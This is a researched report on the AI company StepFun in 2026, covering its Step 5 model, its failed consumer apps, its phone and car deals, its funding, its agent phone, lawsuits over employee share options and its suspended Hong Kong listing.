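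In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies said that StepFun had used the outputs of Claude and GPT models to improve the coding ability of a model they called Step 4. The Chinese government called the accusations groundless. StepFun does not seem to have publicly released a model under that name. Step 4 may have been an internal model, or an earlier name for what became Step 5. The technique, called distillation, resembles what Jiang's Microsoft team did openly with ChatGPT's answers for WizardLM. The agencies complained that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. If they are right about StepFun, some of Step 4's coding ability came from competitors' models rather than from Jiang's plan.

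StepFun released Step 5 Preview on 20 September 2026. It was described as open-source from the start, but 钛媒体's *阶跃Step 5 Preview权重开放* dates the release of its weights to 15 October. Others need these parameter values to run the model themselves. The finished Step 5 followed on 1 December.

Its ranking takes some care to read, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests behind its overall index:

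- The preview scored 44 in September, among the top three open models in the world, according to 爱范儿's *体验完 Step 5 Preview，我发现阶跃重新坐上国产大模型主桌* (2026).
- The same preview scores 29 on a later version of the index, made up of nine tests, in Artificial Analysis' *StepFun*.
- The finished model scored 40 in December, according to 爱范儿's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026).

So Step 5 did not get worse between September and December, although the scores of 44 and 40 suggest that it did. It probably improved a good deal on the preview's 29, though the index may have changed again in between. The December article, which reads like a press release, ranks Step 5 first in the world among models known to have fewer than a trillion parameters. That ranking excludes larger models and every model whose developer keeps its size secret, as the leading American companies do. Step 5 is best described as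 very strong for its size but not at the overall frontier.

The clearer gain is in efficiency. Step 5 uses 53% fewer output tokens per task than the preview, and each task costs 36% less. Its Elo rating on a test of professional office work rose from 1,421 to 1,479. With a 58-point gap, the newer model would be expected to win about 58% of direct comparisons.

StepFun had made Step 5 "narrow and deep", with more layers and fewer parameters in each, so that the model could do more of its reasoning inside the network and write out less of it as text. 每经网's *反思“窄而深”* (2026) reports a discussion at Tsinghua University in which Zhang Xiangyu, now chief scientist, said there was no clear causal evidence that the extra depth had saved tokens. He said much of the saving came from better data in the later stages of training, and that depth alone had not solved reasoning in several steps. For the next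 model he was considering a network that runs the same layers repeatedly, with training signals at intermediate points as well as at the end. His account is more convincing than the benchmark announcements, since a company gains little by admitting that its main design idea may not have worked.

StepFun has clearly reached the second step of the roadmap. By May 2025 it had released 22 models covering text, images, video and sound. There is less evidence of the third step in its main models. Step 5 Preview accepts both text and images, but 爱范儿 lists speech and generation among the company's separate specialised models, and StepFun promotes Step 5 mainly for programming and office work.

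A model that only writes code might still learn something about the physical world. Zhang Xiangyu called code one way of representing that world, but he did not believe it was the final one, since the human brain "obviously" does not understand the world by coding. In December 2026 StepFun was advertising for robotics researchers to build a "reasoning brain" for general-purpose robots and realistic simulations to train it in. So far this is only a job advertisement, but the work it describes is closer to Jiang's world model than anything in Step 5.

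## Running StepFun, from chat apps to phones and a halted listing

When Jiang presented StepFun's first models in March 2024, he also launched two consumer apps, the chat assistant Yuewen (跃问) and Maopaoya (冒泡鸭), which let people talk to invented characters. That month he told the Chinese publication 智能涌现 that StepFun would concentrate on consumers and would not build customised models and install them on clients' own machines, work that became the main business of its rival Zhipu. StepFun was spending several million yuan a month on advertising for each app.

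### The data flywheel

Former product staff told 虎嗅 that they had believed in a "data flywheel", as nearly every Chinese model company did in early 2024. They expected it to work like this:

1. The company builds an app on its own model.
2. The app attracts users, at first with the help of advertising.
3. The users' conversations and feedback give the company new data.
4. The company uses the data to improve the model.
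5. The better model makes the app better, which attracts more users and more data.

StepFun got stuck at the second step. These are the research firm QuestMobile's figures for the leading apps in December 2024:

| App | Developer | Type | Monthly users in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | Assistant | 75.23 million |
| Kimi | Moonshot | Assistant | 21.01 million |
| Wenxiaoyan | Baidu | Assistant | 12.24 million |
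| Xingye | MiniMax | Role-play | 6.64 million |
| Maoxiang | ByteDance | Role-play | 5.37 million |

Yuewen was outside the top ten, and Maopaoya was far behind the leading role-play apps. 虎嗅 attributes this to large companies' ability to direct users of their existing products to their AI apps. That explains Doubao's success, but not that of Kimi or Xingye, whose developers were start-ups like StepFun. Weak technology doesn't fully explain it either, since Step-2 had come fifth in the world on LiveBench a month earlier.

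The fourth step failed too. StepFun's staff found that chats with invented characters did little to improve the model's general abilities. Romantic chats, for example, gave the model practice at flirting but hardly any at solving difficult problems. This was the more serious failure, because more users would not have fixed it. More users would also have increased costs, since StepFun had to run the model for every message and pay for content moderation.

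In December 2024 StepFun stopped most of Maopaoya's advertising and merged its team into Yuewen, which it later renamed 阶跃AI. The company decided to drop Maopaoya in March 2025 and closed it that September. 阶跃AI went through five versions in about half a year, and its purpose kept changing. In June 2026 it had about 506,000 monthly users and ranked 33rd among Chinese AI products.

In May 2025, Jiang said that DeepSeek had disproved the logic of paying for users. DeepSeek had released its app on 11 January that year, and it had more than 110 million downloads by 9 February, with almost no marketing. An exceptional model can therefore spread without advertising, but promotion may still help other companies, and Doubao remained among the three most-used AI apps in March 2026. DeepSeek's app can't have prompted StepFun's first retreat, because StepFun cut Maopaoya's advertising before the app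 existed. Still, Jiang was probably right about StepFun, which had paid for users without keeping enough of them and which ByteDance could outspend indefinitely.

### Supplying phones and cars

StepFun had more success with its second business, supplying models to phone makers that already had customers. By its own count, its models were in more than 42 million phones by early 2026, from brands including OPPO, Honor and ZTE.

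That number is a poor measure of how much people use the models. Guo Tian's DoNews column *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) cites another company figure of nearly 20 million uses a day. If all of those came from the phones, each phone used a StepFun model less than once every two days on average. The column also puts StepFun's 2025 revenue at about 500 million yuan. Even if all of it came from phones, that would be only about 12 yuan per phone.

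In cars, StepFun works mainly with the manufacturer Geely and with Qianli Technology, a car-software company. *Personnel Changes*, from the automotive news site Gasgoo, describes a dashboard assistant built on StepFun's multimodal models and StepFun's support for Qianli's work on driver assistance. Asia Tech Review's *Infrastructure specialist StepFun is China’s next AI IPO contender* gives a target of more than one million vehicles through Geely.

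Commentators disagree about how secure this business is. Guo argued that a model built into a phone or a dashboard is much harder to replace than one developers use over the internet, where they can switch to whichever is cheapest. A critical July 2026 commentary on 虎嗅 argued that phone makers could drop StepFun at any time and that it had no power over prices. Neither cites the contracts, which would settle the question. But StepFun's managers seem to have partly shared the commentary's worry, because they decided to make their own phone. On another company's phone, StepFun has to agree with the manufacturer on what its model can do and which apps it can use, and the buyer may never learn that StepFun supplied it.

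### Yin Qi becomes chairman

StepFun announced on 26 January 2026 that Yin Qi had become chairman. In StepFun's early days, his main job was still at Megvii. Megvii applied to list in Shanghai in March 2021 and withdrew its application in November 2024, having lost more than 10 billion yuan in the meantime. The same month, Yin became chairman of Qianli, which uses StepFun's models, and he still holds that post.

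Accounts differ on whether Yin or Jiang sets StepFun's technical direction. 虎嗅 reports that Yin handles overall strategy, fundraising and the device business, while Jiang runs research and daily operations. Gasgoo reported at the time of the appointment that Yin would set "the overall strategy and technical direction". Both could be true if Yin decides what StepFun's models are for and Jiang decides how to build them. In either case, Jiang gave up a good deal of authority. He had chosen the company's market himself in 2024, but after January 2026 that choice was mainly Yin's.

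StepFun was already moving towards devices with Jiang as chief executive before Yin's appointment, so dividing their roles into research and phones would be too simple. DoNews's StepFun page lists a report from 26 December 2025, a month before the appointment, that StepFun had hired Qi Junyuan, who had led the desktop version of Doubao at ByteDance, to run its phone business. Earlier that month StepFun had released two sets of models that operate phone apps by reading the screen. Yin may well have influenced the move towards devices before he had the title.

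### The money

Yin's appointment came with a funding round of more than 5 billion yuan. StepFun had raised several hundred million dollars in December 2024, from Tencent among others. In May 2026 it raised about $2.5 billion more. According to 鉅亨網, this was the largest single round by a Chinese large-model company at the time, and it brought StepFun's total for the year to more than 20 billion yuan. Tencent invested for the third time, and the Hong Kong Investment Corporation, a government fund, made its first direct investment in a developer of general-purpose models.

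The May round valued StepFun at $10 billion, roughly 135 times its reported 2025 revenue. Investors were clearly betting on much faster growth, a successful listing, or both, rather than paying for the existing phone business at 12 yuan a handset.

StepFun also had to change its legal form before it could list. Like many Chinese start-ups, it had a "red-chip" structure, in which an offshore company, here in the Cayman Islands, controls the business in China. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (April 2026) describes Chinese companies rushing to comply with new regulatory guidance so they could still list abroad. StepFun finished dismantling its structure and became a joint-stock company in late April, according to The Standard's *Stepfun Chinas AI Six Tigers finishes new US25b funding round*.

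### A phone of its own

On 13 July 2026 StepFun presented a device brand called STEPX, an operating system called Step AOS, an assistant called Amoo and a phone called the STEPX Neo, which it described as an "agent phone". To book a hotel on an agent phone, the owner asks the assistant, which operates the travel app for them, instead of opening the app and filling in the form themselves.

ByteDance had already run into the main difficulty with this idea when Meituan, WeChat and Taobao blocked the assistant on its first Doubao phone from pressing buttons in their apps. App companies have reasons to resist, since an assistant that can spend money may do so by mistake, and users who never open an app don't see what else is in it. StepFun tried to get permission first, and signed up Meituan, the travel company Ctrip and the payment service Alipay as early partners. It also promised that the assistant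 would hold each permission only while it needed it, and that users could inspect a record of its actions and undo mistakes with one tap. An undo button can easily reverse a change to a setting, but it can't guarantee that a payment or a message to another person can be taken back.

StepFun announced the phone in July without giving a price, specifications or sale date, four days before the second Doubao phone was due to appear. The commentary on 虎嗅 described the event as an attempt to claim the category before rivals did, and before StepFun applied to list. The timing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it. The phone went on sale in October for 3,999 yuan, which counters the suspicion that it was only a story for investors. StepFun hasn't published sales or margins, so it is unclear whether the phone is a good business. The company now has to pay for hardware development, distribution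 and repairs while it continues to train large models.

In August, TechNode's *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses* (2026) relayed a report that StepFun was moving the phone business into a separate company and keeping the models in the original one. It also said StepFun was hiring a team to sell access to its models abroad, starting with voice models. StepFun had not confirmed the plan, and 虎嗅's long account of the company in November still treated the phone as StepFun's own cost. If the split goes ahead, the division between Yin and Jiang would become one between two companies, and Jiang's would presumably be the one with the models. He would be free of hardware costs but have less say over the product that is supposed to show consumers what his models can do.

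### Jiang in late 2026

Jiang remains chief executive. The business news outlet 界面 gave him that title when he spoke at its anniversary event on 16 September 2026, and 虎嗅 described him on 26 November as still running research and daily operations. Earlier that year, he told an interviewer that StepFun had more than 500 people, nearly 80% of them in algorithms and other technical work.

In his September talk about banks and other financial firms, he said specialised models were moving from isolated uses to becoming part of the industry's infrastructure, according to 界面's *阶跃星辰姜大昕：金融垂类大模型正从单点应用走向金融AI基础设施共建* (2026). He named two new ways of selling software. One is the "forward-deployed engineer", who works with a client to turn its business processes into a working system. The other is "service as software", in which the customer buys finished work, such as a completed credit check, instead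 of a tool for doing it.

This is close to the business he turned down in March 2024, although an engineer can fit a general model into a bank's systems without training a special one. Both kinds of work require staff to learn one client's procedures at a time, and consumer apps looked attractive in large part because they avoided that slow, labour-intensive service. The talk shows that Jiang no longer rules out such work in public, which seems sensible after the apps failed, but one talk to a financial audience does not prove that StepFun has changed its strategy.

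### Departures and share options

StepFun's changes of direction led some of its early staff to leave. Duan Nan, who led video generation, left in June 2025 with several core members of his team. Zhang Xinhao, a partner who ran consumer products and had worked on both apps, left around the same time to start a company. Zhang said a year later that StepFun existed to improve its models, and that people on the product side could do almost nothing to raise the models' upper limit. This is a former executive's view, but it fits what happened to the data flywheel. If the apps' data didn't improve the models, a company organised around models had little reason to prioritise the app teams.

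Some former employees are suing over share options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so it becomes valuable if the company grows. Many early recruits had accepted lower salaries in exchange for options. According to 陆玖商业评论's *阶跃星辰困在期权诉讼里* (2026), a commentary published on 7 December, some of the 2023 agreements gave a reference price of $10. Employees earned half of their options after two years and another quarter after each of the next two years.

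In spring 2026 StepFun contacted at least 30 former employees to buy back their options. It offered 49 yuan (about $7) per option and later raised this to $10. The business news outlet Caixin reported in *阶跃星辰回购离职员工期权引发诉讼* (2026) that talks had broken down and at least ten people had sued in Beijing and Shanghai. At least eight of them want StepFun to transfer their options from the offshore company to the Chinese one, then either buy the options at their current value or let the former employees keep them until the listing. Two others want more than $10 per option in cash.

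The former employees say StepFun was worth about $1 billion when they signed and $10 billion after the May round. Their options would have risen less than tenfold, because about $2.5 billion of the new valuation was money that investors had just put in. If StepFun issued new shares for that money, the older shares were together worth about $7.5 billion, and earlier rounds had already increased the number of shares. By this rough measure, a $10 share from 2023 would be worth less than $75. That is still several times the offer, though it doesn't account for anything the employees might have to pay to exercise their options.

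Caixin reports that most of these people left in 2025, when the company was in difficulty, and that StepFun did not buy back their options when the agreements required. The buyback was due before the company reached its $10 billion valuation. A court could see the delay as a reason to give the employees the later price or what they should have received in 2025, depending on the wording of the contracts.

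StepFun has set aside nearly 100 million yuan for the buybacks, enough for about 1.4 million options at $10 each. 陆玖商业评论, rather than the company, has made the fullest argument on StepFun's side. It argues that a business preparing to list needs a clear record of who owns it, and that an ordinary option is not worth what investors pay for shares with special protections. Both points are reasonable, and they explain why StepFun wanted to buy the options back and why it need not pay the full investor price, but they do not justify $10 in particular.

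A machine-written DoNews digest of 5 December reports that courts have heard three cases in Shanghai and three in Beijing. In the Shanghai cases, some plaintiffs withdrew and others lost at first instance. The Beijing cases were heard on 14 October, with no ruling yet. The digest carries a warning about its reliability, so these details need confirmation.

### The listing stops

StepFun was considering a Hong Kong listing by February 2026, when it reportedly hoped to raise about $500 million. By June the Wall Street Journal expected it to file within days. Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in January, and StepFun hoped to be the third large-model company on the exchange.

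On 24 November the Communist Party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, for suspected serious violations of discipline and law. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing two people familiar with the matter, that StepFun and Infinigence AI, which supplies computing power to AI developers, had suspended their listings soon after the announcement. *陈吉宁落马后* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that China's securities regulator was reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of a $2.2 billion Shanghai fund for new industries. The state investment company that owns the fund had backed both start-ups.

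Chen was president of Tsinghua University before he went into politics, and people in Shanghai's investment circles called him "Principal Chen" because he supported companies founded by its graduates. Unlike Jiang, Yin studied at Tsinghua. Lianhe Zaobao mentions Yin's degree but reports no dealings between him and Chen. One of Reuters's sources said that almost every AI company in Shanghai had sought Chen's help meeting investors or showing its technology at industry events, so a connection with him would not make StepFun unusual.

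Lianhe Zaobao's account of the Reuters report mentions no wrongdoing by StepFun. Christopher Beddor, a China analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, said such reviews are an unavoidable risk of doing business in China, because when an official falls, investigators examine every major project he was involved in. StepFun raised a lot of money in 2026 and can probably wait a while. But it is paying both to train models and to sell phones, and it has no date for resuming the listing.
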